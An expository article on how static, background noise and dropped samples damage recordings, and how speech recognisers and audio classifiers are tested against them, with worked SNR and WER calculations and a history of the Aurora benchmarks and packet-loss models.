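# Static, background noise and dropped samples in tests of speech recognition and audio classification

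## How recorders damage sound, and how the damage is measured

Speech recognition turns recorded speech into text. Audio classification sorts recordings into fixed categories, such as types of street sound or emotions in a voice. Systems for both do well on clean recordings and worse on damaged ones, and researchers measure the difference with robustness tests. A tester takes recordings with known answers, applies a corruption (a change that damages the signal but leaves the correct answer the same), and compares the errors before and after. Such tests go back to the 1970s and now extend to audio-language models, which take sound as input and answer questions about it in text.

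Recording equipment damages sound in three main ways, each at a different stage of recording. It adds static, a hiss that comes from the equipment itself. It picks up background noise, which is any real sound other than the target, such as traffic or other voices. It also drops samples, which leaves gaps in the recording or shortens it.

### From air pressure to a file

Sound is a rapid variation in air pressure. Most phones sense it with a MEMS (micro-electro-mechanical system) microphone, a silicon chip in a package about three millimetres long. *Fingerprinting Smart Devices Through Embedded Acoustic Components* (2014) describes the chip as a variable capacitor, with a narrow gap between a flexible diaphragm and a stiff, perforated backplate. As pressure moves the diaphragm, the width of the gap and the voltage across it change together. That voltage is tiny, so a second chip amplifies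 it.

A converter then measures the voltage at regular intervals. Speech recognisers usually work with 16,000 measurements, or samples, per second (16 kHz). This rate preserves frequencies up to 8 kHz, which carry nearly everything that distinguishes one speech sound from another. The converter also rounds each measurement to one of a finite number of levels, a step called quantisation. A 16-bit file has 65,536 levels. On the usual software scale of −1 to 1, its rounding error stays below about 0.000016, too little to matter. An 8-bit file has only 256 levels, so the error can reach 0.004 and quiet speech sounds grainy.

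Speech often fills very little of that scale. In *Understanding Microphone Sensitivity*, the manufacturer Analog Devices gives one of its digital microphones a sensitivity of −26 dB relative to full scale, so a tone of 94 dB sound pressure level (one pascal, roughly a lawnmower at close range) peaks at 0.05. Conversation at one metre is nearer 60 dB, and a tone at that level would peak at about 0.001. Recorders compensate by multiplying the signal by an amount that varies between devices, which raises the noise along with the speech.

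### Static

Air molecules and electrons never stop jostling, and a microphone turns some of that motion into voltage. Peng, Hsu and Huang (2025), in *Analysis of Structural Design Variations in MEMS Capacitive Microphones*, give the power of this thermal noise, per hertz of bandwidth, as

4 · k · T · R

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and R is the acoustic resistance, the friction that air meets as it squeezes past the diaphragm and through the holes in the backplate. The amplifier adds noise of its own. When Shubham, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel MEMS Capacitive Microphone with Semiconstrained Diaphragm*, broke down the noise of their microphone by source, the amplifier chip came out as the largest contributor at 38%, ahead of air friction at the backplate.

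Manufacturers summarise a microphone's noise in one number, its signal-to-noise ratio. Peng and colleagues measured this ratio in an echo-free chamber, as the difference in decibels between the microphone's output for a sound of one pascal at 1 kHz and its output in silence. Their designs reached 53 to 61 dBA, where the A means that frequencies are weighted by the ear's sensitivity to them. Commercial microphones of the same size reach 62.5 to 66 dBA.

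A microphone's datasheet gives its signal-to-noise ratio relative to a sound of one pascal, which is 94 dB, so the ratio is 94 dB minus the level of the hiss. Peña-García, Aguilera-Cortés and colleagues define it this way in *Design and Modeling of a MEMS Dual-Backplate Capacitive Microphone with Spring-Supported Diaphragm* (2018). A city-noise sensor in *The Implementation of Low-cost Urban Acoustic Monitoring Devices* (2016) has a ratio of 64.1 dBA and a hiss equivalent to a sound of 29.9 dBA, which add up to 94.

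The static from a modern microphone in good condition is about 30 dB quieter than conversation measured at 60 dB from one metre away. In the open air a voice loses 6 dB with each doubling of distance, so at eight metres the difference is only about 12 dB. When the talker is close, the static is therefore far weaker than in the many robustness tests that use signal-to-noise ratios of 10 dB or 0 dB. Those ratios better match a faint or distant voice, old equipment or a failing part.

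Testers imitate static by adding a random number to every sample:

y = x + n, where each n follows N(0, s²)

Here x is the clean sample, y is the damaged one, and N(0, s²) is the normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The noise is drawn independently for each sample. This corruption is called additive white Gaussian noise, or white noise for short.

The values of Gaussian noise follow a bell curve, with about 68% of them between −s and s and about 95% between −2s and 2s. In white noise, no sample helps to predict the next, so the noise has equal power at every frequency. Noise can have either property without the other. Adding or subtracting s at each sample according to a coin flip produces noise that is white but not Gaussian. Filtering the treble out of white Gaussian noise leaves it Gaussian but no longer white.

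Real device noise is often not white. For *Design and implementation of a multi-octave-band audio camera for realtime diagnosis*, Vanwynsberghe, Marchiano and colleagues (2016) recorded silence in an anechoic chamber with 128 MEMS microphones of the same type. The average spectrum peaked at 300 Hz and matched none of the standard noise colours. In the city-noise sensor, a filter that compensated for the microphone's weak bass also amplified low-frequency noise. Transistors add flicker noise, which is strongest at low frequencies. To reduce this noise, the preamplifier in *Readout Circuits for Capacitive Sensors* has the largest input transistor that would fit.

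The Gaussian assumption holds up better, because thermal noise is the sum of the motions of enormous numbers of particles, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. It fails for mains hum, the crackle of a loose connector and coarse quantisation.

The colour of the noise matters a good deal for speech. Most of the power in speech lies below about 1 kHz. White noise in a 16 kHz recording has equal power in bands of equal width from 0 to 8 kHz, so seven-eighths of its power is above 1 kHz, where it masks faint, high-pitched consonants such as *s* and *f* while the vowels still stand out. Noise with the low-frequency peak that Vanwynsberghe and colleagues measured would largely spare those consonants. *Source code for speechbrain.augment.time_domain*, by Plantinga, Ravanelli and Dumoulin Bertucci, is part of the open-source speech toolkit SpeechBrain. It adds white noise by default but can also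 make pink noise by dividing the spectrum of white noise by a power of the frequency.

### Background noise

Pressure waves from different sources add together in the air, and a microphone records the sum. Even a perfect recorder would capture a running dishwasher along with the person talking. *CHiME-6 Challenge* (Watanabe, Mandel and colleagues, 2020) describes demanding recordings of twenty dinner parties in real homes, each at least two hours long. At each party, four friends cooked, ate and talked while six Microsoft Kinect devices recorded them. The recordings include noise from kitchen appliances, air conditioning and people moving about, and the guests talk over one another.

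Since the waves add, the model is again an addition:

y = x + g·b

where b is a recording of noise alone and g is a gain, a single number that sets how loud the noise is. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *A Benchmarking on Cloud based Speech-To-Text Services for French Speech*, used this recipe to test four commercial recognisers. They mixed 96 noise recordings of 18 types, among them traffic, typing, vacuum cleaners and restaurants, into 6,693 French utterances.

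Unlike static, background noise rises and falls, so it may drown out one word but not the next. It may also contain speech, which a recogniser can transcribe by mistake. Mixing speech and noise in software leaves out the way people raise their voices in a noisy room and the echoes that the walls add to both the speech and the noise.

### Dropped samples

The hardware stores new samples from the converter in a buffer, a small block of memory, which the recording program empties at intervals. *If the PCM subchannel stops during capture* (QNX, 2024), documentation for an operating system common in cars and industrial machines, describes what happens when a more urgent process interrupts the program for too long. The buffer fills, the hardware has nowhere to put new samples, and capture stops. If recording resumed once there was space, the file would join the sound from before the interruption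 directly to the sound after it.

Recorders can also lose samples because the crystals that time two devices never run at exactly the same rate. The devices used for *LibriWASN* (2023), a set of meeting recordings, ran within about 20 parts per million of a reference sound card, though earlier researchers had found differences above 100 parts per million. At 16 kHz, 20 parts per million amounts to about one sample every three seconds, or 72 milliseconds (ms) in an hour. This drift is harmless on a single recorder, but it can cause gaps when software combines two devices into one stream. PortAudio (2004), an open-source library that many programs use to record and play sound, discards samples when one device runs ahead and inserts silence when it falls behind.

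Networks also cause loss when a device sends speech to a remote server and some packets never arrive.

Gaps are common enough to affect researchers' own collections. Two independent sound cards dropped samples at random during the making of *Libri-adhoc40* (2021), a collection of speech recorded with many scattered microphones. The Kinects at the dinner parties dropped whole blocks of samples. Raissi, Pascual and Omologo report in *Sample Drop Detection for Distant-speech Recognition with Asynchronous Devices Distributed in Space* (2019) that single drops in the Kinect recordings lasted from a few milliseconds to more than a hundred, and that in many sessions they added up to a shift of over a second between devices. The drift that Watanabe and colleagues corrected in the same recordings was much smaller, typically under 100 ms in two and a half hours.

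A drop of this kind can be hard to see in the damaged file because nothing marks the place. A vowel, for example, is just shorter than it was. Raissi and colleagues searched for drops by sliding the spectrum of one device's recording along another's until the two matched. Where samples were missing, the offset that gave the best match jumped by exactly the length of the loss. Watanabe and colleagues had a better reference, an undamaged soundtrack recovered from the Kinects' video files. They used it to locate each drop and inserted zeros there, which restored the timing but not the lost speech.

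For tests, the model of a gap filled with zeros is a multiplication:

y = m·x

where m is a mask, a list of zeros and ones as long as the recording. A one keeps its sample and a zero erases it. In random drop, each entry of m is zero with the same probability p, independently of the rest. In structured drop, the zeros come in consecutive runs. With p = 0.1, random drop erases about 1,600 scattered samples from each second of 16 kHz audio; structured drop can erase the same number as one silence of 100 ms. These are very different kinds of damage, although the share of lost samples is identical.

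SpeechBrain's version erases one to three runs per clip by default, each 100 to 1,000 samples long, or about 6 to 63 ms at 16 kHz. If the recorder cuts out the lost samples, multiplication no longer describes the result, because y is shorter than x and everything after the gap arrives early.

### Signal-to-noise ratio

To compare tests, researchers need a measure of how strong the noise is relative to the speech. The usual one is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech divided by the power of the noise, in decibels:

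SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P_speech / P_noise) = 20 · log₁₀(r_speech / r_noise)

The r in the second form is the root-mean-square level, or RMS, which is the square root of the average squared sample. Power is the square of the RMS, so the 10 becomes a 20. For white noise, the RMS is the standard deviation s. At 0 dB speech and noise have equal power, at 10 dB the speech has ten times the power, and below 0 dB the noise is stronger. This ratio describes a recording and differs from the figure on a microphone's datasheet, which assumes a sound of 94 dB.

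If speech has an RMS of 0.05 and white noise has s = 0.0158, the ratio of their levels is 3.16 and the SNR is 20 · log₁₀(3.16) = 10 dB. Adding the same noise to a quieter recording with an RMS of 0.01 lowers the ratio to 0.63 and the SNR to about −4 dB. The talker in the quieter recording may have said the same words just as clearly, but farther from the microphone.

| RMS of the speech | SNR when s = 0.0158 | s needed for 10 dB |
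| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 22 dB | 0.0632 |
| 0.10 | 16 dB | 0.0316 |
| 0.05 | 10 dB | 0.0158 |
| 0.02 | 2 dB | 0.0063 |
| 0.01 | −4 dB | 0.0032 |

A test that fixes s for all its recordings is therefore mild on the loud ones and brutal on the quiet ones, and its average score depends on how loudly people happened to record the data. To fix the difficulty instead, the tester works backwards from a chosen SNR:

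s = r_speech / 10^(SNR/20)

and, for recorded noise, g = r_speech / (r_b · 10^(SNR/20)), where r_b is the RMS of the noise recording.

*Quantifying Quanvolutional Neural Networks Robustness for Speech in Healthcare Applications* (Tran, Kashyap and Pathirana, 2026) tests classifiers for emotions and voice disorders with white noise scaled to each clip's standard deviation. The six severity levels, or fixed noise strengths, run from 0.01 to 0.25 times that deviation, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of about 40 dB down to 12 dB however loud the clip is. SpeechBrain's mixing code also works from a chosen SNR, but it turns the speech down as it turns the noise up. At 0 dB it halves the speech level and adds noise at that same level, and the mixture never has a higher RMS than the original at any SNR.

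Tests at the same SNR can still differ in difficulty. If a tester computes the RMS over a whole clip, as SpeechBrain does, pauses lower it. In a clip that is half silence, noise set at 10 dB is really at 13 dB while the person is speaking. Different noises at the same SNR also do different amounts of harm. Over the same five noise strengths, Xu and colleagues found that IBM's service got a median of 29.63% of words wrong across all noise types and 46.51% wrong in restaurant noise.

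### What a model receives and what it returns

Most recognisers and many classifiers do not work on the samples directly. Their usual input is a log-mel spectrogram, a table of sound energy with one column for each short stretch of time and one row for each frequency band. To make one, software cuts the waveform into overlapping windows, typically 25 ms long (400 samples at 16 kHz) with a new window every 10 ms (160 samples). A Fourier transform gives the energy at each frequency within a window. The software then sums the energy into a few dozen bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, much like the resolution of human hearing, and takes the logarithm. Tran and colleagues write the result as

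S(i, m) = log( Σₖ |X(m, k)|² · Mᵢ(k) + ε )

where X(m, k) is the transform of window m at frequency k, Mᵢ(k) is the weight of that frequency in band i, and ε is a tiny constant, 10⁻¹⁰ in their case, that keeps the logarithm defined when the energy is zero. One second of speech becomes about a hundred columns.

The logarithm makes quiet detail matter more, which suits clean speech but leaves the model more sensitive to static. Noise hardly changes the cells where speech is loud, but it fills the faint ones and erases the contrast between them. A run of zeros longer than a window empties whole columns, setting every cell to log(10⁻¹⁰), about −23. A live microphone would not normally produce such a column, since even a silent room has some hiss. If the gap is cut out instead of filled with zeros, its columns are missing from the spectrogram.

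A speech recogniser outputs a string of words, while an audio classifier scores each label on its list and picks the one with the highest score. Testers usually grade classifiers by accuracy, the share of clips labelled correctly. One of the data sets that Tran and colleagues used has seven equally common emotions, so random guessing would score about 14%.

Accuracy under noise and the loss of accuracy caused by noise are different quantities, and they can rank models differently. Tran and colleagues compared an ordinary small neural network with networks whose first layer simulates a quantum circuit. On recordings of healthy and disordered voices under white noise, the quantum-style networks made 2% to 4% fewer errors than the ordinary one. Yet measured from each model's own clean score, they lost about 1.7 to 1.9 times as much. The ordinary network had started lower and had less to lose.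 (The second comparison is shaky in any case: over ten runs its standard deviation was about as large as the figure itself, or larger.)

Grading a recogniser takes more care, because its transcript can have the wrong number of words. The standard measure is the word error rate (WER). Software aligns the transcript with the words actually spoken, in whichever way needs the fewest corrections, and computes

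WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of substituted words, D the deleted words, I the inserted words and N the number of words spoken. Suppose someone says "please move my meeting to nine on Friday", and the recogniser writes "please move the meeting nine on Friday morning". It has substituted *the* for *my*, deleted *to* and inserted *morning*. That is three errors in eight words, a WER of 37.5%.

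Insertions count as errors but do not add to N, so the rate can exceed 100%. If the speaker says only "stop" and the transcript reads "so I stopped", the WER is 300%. Xu and colleagues saw rates above 100% in 2021 when IBM's service transcribed their noisiest recordings. In their tests, substitutions were the most common error in clean speech, but deletions rose sharply once the SNR fell below 10 dB. Every error counts equally in the WER, whatever its type or effect on the meaning. Hearing *nine* as *five*, which would spoil the appointment, adds as much to the rate as hearing *my* as *the*.

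## Recognisers trained on clean speech, from the 1970s to the Aurora tests of 2000

Recognisers from the 1970s to the 1990s had low word error rates in conditions like those of their training recordings, but high ones in almost all others. In *Acoustical and Environmental Robustness in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Acero observed in the early 1990s that even systems built to handle any speaker often did very poorly with a different microphone or in a different room. Noise that people barely noticed could make these systems useless.

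A typical recogniser of the 1970s stored a template for each word in its vocabulary, a small table of spectral measurements from a recording of that word. It compared each new word with every template, stretching or squeezing time to line the two up, and returned the closest match. In the 1980s hidden Markov models replaced templates. Such a model represents a word as a chain of states, roughly its successive sounds, and gives each state a probability distribution over spectral values. The recogniser then picks the words whose chains make the recording most probable. Both designs match patterns, and Droppo and Acero, in *Environmental Robustness* (2008), attribute the trouble with noise to this, because such systems make errors on patterns unlike their training data, and noise produces such patterns.

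### What noise does to a log spectrum

Consider a single cell of a log-mel spectrogram. Noise adds to the speech waveform, so at each frequency the power of the mixture is

|Y|² = |X|² + |N|² + 2·|X|·|N|·cos θ

where X is the speech, N is the noise and θ is the angle between their phases. Speech and noise have nothing to do with each other, so the last term is as often negative as positive, and it nearly cancels over the frequencies in a band. That leaves the sum of the two powers. Now let x, n and y be the natural logarithms of the band's power in the speech, the noise and the mixture:

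y = x + ln(1 + exp(n − x))

In decibels the same formula is y = x + 10·log₁₀(1 + 10^((n−x)/10)), so how much the noise raises the level in a band depends only on how far the speech in that band lies above or below the noise.

| Speech relative to noise in the band | Rise in the cell | Mixture relative to noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +20 dB | 0.04 dB | 20.04 dB |
| +10 dB | 0.4 dB | 10.4 dB |
| 0 dB | 3.0 dB | 3.0 dB |
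| −10 dB | 10.4 dB | 0.4 dB |
| −20 dB | 20.04 dB | 0.04 dB |

Noise barely changes the loud cells of a spectrogram but raises faint ones to just above the noise level. Suppose a frequency band measures 50 dB during a vowel, 25 dB during one consonant and 20 dB during another. Adding noise at 35 dB changes these levels to 50.1, 35.4 and 35.1 dB. The vowel's level is almost unchanged, but the difference between the two consonants shrinks from 5 dB to 0.3 dB.

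Such a shift greatly reduces the probability that a hidden Markov model assigns to the correct word. If the model's distribution for the first consonant has a mean of 25 dB and a standard deviation of 5 dB, the noisy cell lies about two standard deviations away, where the probability density is roughly a ninth of its peak. The model multiplies these factors across windows as if they were independent, so ten windows, or a tenth of a second of speech, make the correct word more than two billion times less probable. A wrong word with more energy in that band is penalised less and may be chosen instead.

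Even a seemingly mild overall SNR of 20 dB could do harm, because the ratio is based on the average power of the speech, which comes mostly from vowels. Weak consonants can be 20 or 30 dB weaker than the vowels, which puts them at or below the noise.

White noise does the most damage at the top of the spectrum, where it covers consonants such as *s* and *f*. Mel bands make this worse because they widen with frequency. On the usual mel scale, a band centred on 6 kHz is about 5.6 times as wide as one centred on 500 Hz, so it takes in 7.5 dB more white noise. Noise 20 dB below a vowel at 500 Hz raises the energy in that band by 0.04 dB, but noise 10 dB above an *f* at 6 kHz raises it by 10.4 dB and makes the *f* almost indistinguishable from hiss. Words such as *fin* and *thin* therefore become hard to tell apart, though their vowels stay clear.

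An earlier textbook chapter, also titled *Environmental Robustness*, describes white noise as a useful concept that seldom occurs in practice. It approximates the noise of fans, air conditioners and car engines as pink, with most of its energy at low frequencies, away from the consonants. In the chapter's simulations of a frequency band with noise at 0 dB, the noisy values still roughly follow a bell curve when clean speech averages 10 dB. When the speech averages only 5 dB, the curve becomes lopsided, because the noise raises the low values but not the high ones. Shifting the averages of a model trained on clean speech therefore cannot fully correct for the noise.

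### Subtracting the noise

An obvious remedy is to take the noise out again before recognition. Boll (1979), in *Suppression of Acoustic Noise in Speech Using Spectral Subtraction*, did so with little computation. The method has five steps:

1. Cut the recording into short overlapping windows and compute the spectrum of each.
2. Average the spectra of the windows in which nobody is speaking. This is the estimate of the noise.
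3. Subtract the estimate from the spectrum of every window.
4. Where the result is negative, set it to zero.
5. Combine what remains with the phases of the noisy recording and convert it back into a waveform.

Since the output is ordinary sound, any speech system can use it. *Enhancement of speech corrupted by acoustic noise* (Berouti, Schwartz and Makhoul, 1979) describes a version that subtracts power, which makes the method's flaw easy to work out. In Gaussian noise, the power at one frequency varies from window to window following an exponential distribution, so it exceeds its average about 37% of the time (1/e). Subtracting the average removes the other 63% of the values and leaves isolated peaks at frequencies that keep changing. Each peak sounds like a very short tone, so the steady hiss becomes a random tinkling, which researchers call musical noise.

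Boll applied further processing to weaken this residue. Berouti and colleagues subtracted more than the average noise and kept every value above a minimum level, so that a little steady noise covered the remaining tones. Subtracting three times the average leaves peaks only 5% of the time (e⁻³). Subtracting more also removes more of the speech, starting with the faint consonants that the noise had nearly buried.

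The minimum level matters even more to a recogniser than to a listener, who hears a zeroed cell as brief silence. The recogniser takes the cell's logarithm, which is an extremely negative number unlike anything in clean speech. Droppo and Acero warn more generally that enhancement designed for human ears does not always improve recognition, because people and recognisers tolerate different distortions.

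The method also assumes that the noise measured during a pause stays the same during speech, when the software subtracts it. This is reasonable for a fan but not for a slamming door or another person's voice.

### Putting the noise into the training speech

In 1987 Lippmann and Martin left the test recording alone and changed the training speech. Their multi-style training took its name from styles of talking. Speakers recorded the vocabulary in several ways, for instance fast or loudly, to prepare the recogniser for voices under stress. The same idea works for noise, and the name multi-condition training later became common for that use. (Neural networks went on to learn from noisy speech in much the same way.)

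If designers know what noise a recogniser will meet, Droppo and Acero recommend training it on speech in that noise, which is called matched-condition training. If they don't know, Droppo and Acero recommend training it on many kinds of noise that it might plausibly meet. Designers can mix noise samples into the clean training speech instead of recording it all again. A model that has to fit the same sound at many noise levels ends up with broader distributions, which overlap more and separate the sounds less well. It does slightly worse in any one condition than a model trained for that condition alone, but far better than a model trained for the wrong one.

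A recogniser trained on clean speech can also use the mismatch formula to correct its model for noise. If the model has a speech level of 30 dB for a state in some band, and the pause before the utterance contains noise at 35 dB, the formula predicts 36.2 dB for the mixture. Parallel model combination applies this correction throughout the model. Droppo and Acero present it as a less computationally demanding substitute for a brute-force method that would mix the noise of each new utterance into the whole training set and train a new recogniser before transcribing the utterance.

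### People and machines in the same noise

To see how much the remedies had achieved by the mid-1990s, Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, collected studies that had tested people and recognisers on the same or similar speech. The studies of noise and microphones gave these error rates:

| Speech and conditions | People | Recogniser, no adaptation | Recogniser, best adaptation |
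| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newspaper sentences, car noise at 10 dB | about 1% | over 40% | 12.8% |
| Single digits, noise at 0 dB | under 1% | almost 100% | 40% |
| Business news in an office, close microphone | about 0.4% | not given | 6.6% |
| Business news in an office, cheap microphone | 0.8% | not given | about 24% |

For the newspaper sentences, which had a 5,000-word vocabulary, the testers added noise recorded in a car at about 60 miles per hour to speech from a quiet room. The recogniser used a few seconds of noise alone to adjust its model, then transcribed each sentence. Without the adjustment, its error rate was above 40% even at 16 dB. People's error rate was about 1% at every noise level tested, and also without noise. On the digits, all the recognisers had error rates of only about 2% in quiet, but they were unusable when the noise was as strong as the speech.

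The human figures are somewhat too favourable, because listeners could replay the sentences, experimenters corrected the listeners' spelling, and the office figures are majority votes among three people. The machine figures are also too favourable, because Lippmann took the best published system for each task, after its developers had tuned it to that task, and the car noise was steady, with samples available in advance. Correcting for these advantages would probably not change the overall result, since most of the gaps are tenfold or more.

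Lippmann's evidence suggests that using knowledge of language to fill in what noise hides is only part of how people cope with it. On nonsense sentences built from 1,000 short words, such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive", listeners in quiet got 2% of the words wrong. A recogniser with a vocabulary of the same size, and no information about which words tend to follow which, got 17% wrong. With a simple grammar, its error rate fell to 3.6%. The recogniser was poor at identifying the sounds themselves even without noise, and the grammar compensated for this.

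Lippmann also pointed out that many recognisers turned coughs, bangs and other passing noises into well-formed sentences because they could not reject sounds that were not speech. Users had to press a button to talk or wear a microphone close to the mouth.

### The Aurora-2 recipe

The studies in Lippmann's comparison used different words, noises and adaptation data, so they could not show which remedy worked best. In 2000, Hirsch and Pearce published a common test, which they had built for a working group of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. The group wanted phones to compute the spectral measurements and send only those to a recogniser on a server, so it needed to know which measurements worked best in noise.

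The test, Aurora-2, is a recipe that anyone with the data can follow:

1. Take recordings of Americans reading strings of one to seven digits. The vocabulary is eleven words, *one* to *nine* plus *zero* and *oh*. Reduce the sampling rate to 8 kHz, as on the telephone.
2. Pass the speech and the noise through G.712, a standard filter that imitates the frequency response of telephone equipment.
3. Choose one of eight recorded noises: a subway train, babble (many voices at once), a car, an exhibition hall, a restaurant, a street, an airport or a railway station.
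4. Cut out a random stretch of the noise as long as the speech, scale it to the chosen SNR and add it. The steps are 20, 15, 10, 5, 0 and −5 dB, plus a clean version.
5. Train the recogniser on 8,440 strings from 110 speakers, either all clean or in a multi-condition version. The latter mixes clean strings with strings in the first four noises, at 20 dB down to 5 dB.
6. Test it on strings from 104 other speakers, in three sets. Set A uses the four noises from the training speech. Set B uses the other four. Set C uses one noise from each group, but with a different telephone filter.

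The mixing step follows the method that Hirsch (2001), in *Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends*, describes for a later test with a larger vocabulary. According to the ISLRN catalogue entry for *AURORA Project Database 2.0*, the first release lacked the clean training set, the unfamiliar noises and the second filter. Adding these let researchers separate what a recogniser had learned about particular noises from what carried over to new ones.

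Droppo and Acero give typical baseline results as word accuracies. Converted to word error rates and averaged over the three sets, they are:

| SNR | Trained on clean speech | Multi-condition training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 20 dB | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 15 dB | 14.8% | 2.0% |
| 10 dB | 34.0% | 4.0% |
| 5 dB | 61.6% | 10.6% |
| 0 dB | 84.6% | 33.6% |
| −5 dB | 92.9% | 70.5% |

The recogniser trained on clean speech makes 14 times as many errors at 20 dB as it does on clean recordings, although noise at that level would hardly bother a listener. At 10 dB it gets a third of the digits wrong. Multi-condition training cuts the average error rate between 20 and 0 dB from about 42% to 10%, but adds just under two errors per thousand words in clean speech.

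Multi-condition training also helped with unfamiliar noise. The recogniser's average error was 8.6% on set A and 10.2% on set B, whose noises were not in its training data. The unfamiliar telephone filter in set C raised the error slightly more, to 12.0%. A developer who could not predict the exact noise could therefore still get most of the benefit by training on a few ordinary kinds.

### How far the digits were from human hearing

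Meyer (2013), in *What's the difference?*, tested human listeners, which Hirsch and Pearce had not done. Five native speakers of American English and five Germans heard digit strings from Aurora-2 in five of its noise conditions. The native speakers got 0.5% of the words wrong at 5 dB, 3.6% at 0 dB and 17.7% at −5 dB. The Germans did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

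Meyer also ran the test's original recogniser on the same noises. It modelled each digit as a chain of 16 states and described each window of sound with 39 numbers derived from the log-mel spectrogram and its changes over time. To compare it with people, Meyer estimated the SNR at which each got half the words right. For people this was about −10 dB, a figure extrapolated from another study. For the recogniser it was about 0 dB after multi-condition training, which included noisy speech, and 11 dB after clean training. Newer ways of computing the spectral measurements, some modelled on hearing, cut the 10 dB gap between people and the multi-condition recogniser to about 6 dB.

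Listeners and the recogniser also did worst in different conditions. Listeners had the most trouble with babble, getting 30% of words wrong at −5 dB, compared with 12% to 17% in the other noises. At 0 dB, the recogniser with multi-condition training did worst in subway noise with the unfamiliar telephone filter, where it missed 62% of the words. Listeners missed 4% there, and the change of filter gave them no special trouble.

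### Why the digits became too easy

Researchers adopted Aurora-2 quickly, and scores on it rose just as fast. In *Improvements to the IBM Aurora 2 multi-condition system* (2002), Saon and Huerta reported 93.3% word accuracy. Nakamura, Takeda and colleagues, in *AURORA-2J* (2005), credited Aurora-2 and its successors with a significant impact on research and built a Japanese version.

The quieter conditions in the Aurora test soon did little to separate methods. The baseline with multi-condition training already had an error rate of only 1% to 2% at 20 and 15 dB, so almost any decent method did well there. About two-thirds of the errors in the average from 20 to 0 dB came from 0 dB alone, where the noise is as loud as the speech, so researchers who compared two methods by their averages were largely comparing them at that level. They could also improve their scores with a better recogniser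 rather than greater resistance to noise. Many groups built stronger models than the original, and their results could not be compared until the community agreed on a more complex standard recogniser.

The mixtures were also artificial. In a crowded restaurant, for example, few people speak 20 dB louder than the background noise. Droppo and Acero still concluded that artificial mixtures were adequate for testing, because methods that did well on Aurora-2 also tended to do well on Aurora-3, a set of digits recorded in real cars in other European languages. Car noise is unusually steady, though, so Aurora-3 was an easy test of that conclusion.

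The small vocabulary was a more serious limitation. With eleven words, a recogniser can use a detailed model of each whole word, and even a damaged vowel is often enough to tell *five* from *two*. In a vocabulary of thousands, many words differ by a single consonant, and noise tends to hide consonants. Aurora-4 repeated the tests with newspaper sentences and a 5,000-word vocabulary. Some methods that had worked on the digits needed too much computation for the larger task, and others failed. Aurora-4 was also much harder to set up, so researchers cited it less often and many continued to report results on digits.

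## Lost packets and dropped samples, from the 2000s to today

The Aurora tests only added noise to speech, whereas dropped samples remove part of it. The harm depends more on where the missing samples fall and what the software puts in their place than on how many are missing.

### Scattered samples

When random drop zeroes each sample with probability p, a sample keeps on average a share 1 − p of its value, so the damaged recording splits into a quieter copy of the original and an error:

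y = m·x = (1 − p)·x + e, where e = (m − (1 − p))·x

If each sample drops out with probability p = 0.1, the average output is 0.9x. Relative to that average, the error is −0.9x where a sample drops out (m = 0) and 0.1x where it survives (m = 1). The errors average zero, since 0.1 × (−0.9x) + 0.9 × 0.1x = 0, and their average square is 0.1 × 0.81x² + 0.9 × 0.01x² = 0.09x², or p(1 − p)x² in general. Because the samples drop out independently, the errors at different samples are uncorrelated, which is what makes noise white.

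The quieter copy has power (1 − p)²x². Dividing this by the power of the error gives a simple ratio:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀((1 − p) / p)

| Samples lost | SNR | Change in volume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 20.0 dB | −0.1 dB |
| 10% | 9.5 dB | −0.9 dB |
| 20% | 6.0 dB | −1.9 dB |
| 30% | 3.7 dB | −3.1 dB |
| 50% | 0 dB | −6.0 dB |

Random drop therefore acts much like static, except that its noise gets louder and quieter with the speech. Ordinary white noise has the same power throughout a recording, so at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB it drowns out a consonant 20 dB weaker than the vowels. The error from random drop is proportional to the signal, so it shrinks when the speaker gets quieter and almost vanishes in pauses. With a tenth of the samples gone, an *s* and a vowel are each about 9.5 dB above their own noise.

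Vowels lose some detail. The error spreads evenly from 0 to 8 kHz, so each 1 kHz band receives an eighth of it, which is 18.5 dB below the vowel's total power. Any part of the vowel's upper spectrum weaker than the error in its band disappears.

Software that knows which samples are missing can repair much of the damage by replacing each one with the average of its two neighbours. For a pure tone sampled at 16 kHz, that average equals the true value multiplied by cos(2πf/16,000), where f is the tone's frequency in hertz. At 500 Hz the average is within 2% of the true value. At 4 kHz it is always zero, which is no better than leaving the gap alone, and at 6 kHz it has the wrong sign. The method therefore suits vowels but would make a high-frequency sound such as *s* worse.

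### Runs of samples

A buffer or a network packet holds hundreds of samples, so real losses mostly come in runs. At 16 kHz, a run of 1,600 samples lasts 100 ms, about as long as one speech sound. If the run is replaced with zeros, seven or eight columns of the spectrogram are empty, a few at the edges lose part of their energy, and the rest are unchanged. If the run covers the *f* of *fin*, the remaining audio sounds like a clear recording of *in*.

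If a run of dropped samples holds a tenth of the energy of the speech, the calculation above gives an SNR of 9.5 dB, the same as for 10% of samples dropped at random. But the random losses make every sound a little noisy, while the run removes one sound and leaves most of the others perfect. A test of dropped samples therefore has to state the lengths of the gaps as well as the share lost.

When the lost samples are scattered, closing the gaps makes the speech faster and higher. With 10% of samples gone, a recording plays in nine-tenths of the time and a 200 Hz voice comes out at about 222 Hz. The speed-up is also uneven. Over a 25 ms window, the timing typically differs by about seven samples from that of a steady speed-up, which is nearly half a cycle at 1 kHz, so the higher frequencies blur.

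### A model of bursts

Lost packets come in bursts, because router congestion and weak radio signals last for a while. The usual model, called the Gilbert model, has two states, one in which packets arrive and one in which they are lost. Before each packet, it may switch states, with a fixed probability for each direction.

Suppose each packet holds 20 ms of speech. The chance of entering the loss state is 0.02 and the chance of leaving it is 0.18. Over a long call the share of packets lost is

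0.02 / (0.02 + 0.18) = 10%

A burst lasts 1/0.18 = 5.6 packets on average, or 111 ms, and the stretches of good reception between bursts average 50 packets, or one second. About 14% of bursts run longer than 200 ms (0.82¹⁰). If packets were lost independently at the same 10% rate, the average burst would last 22 ms and practically none would run longer than 200 ms.

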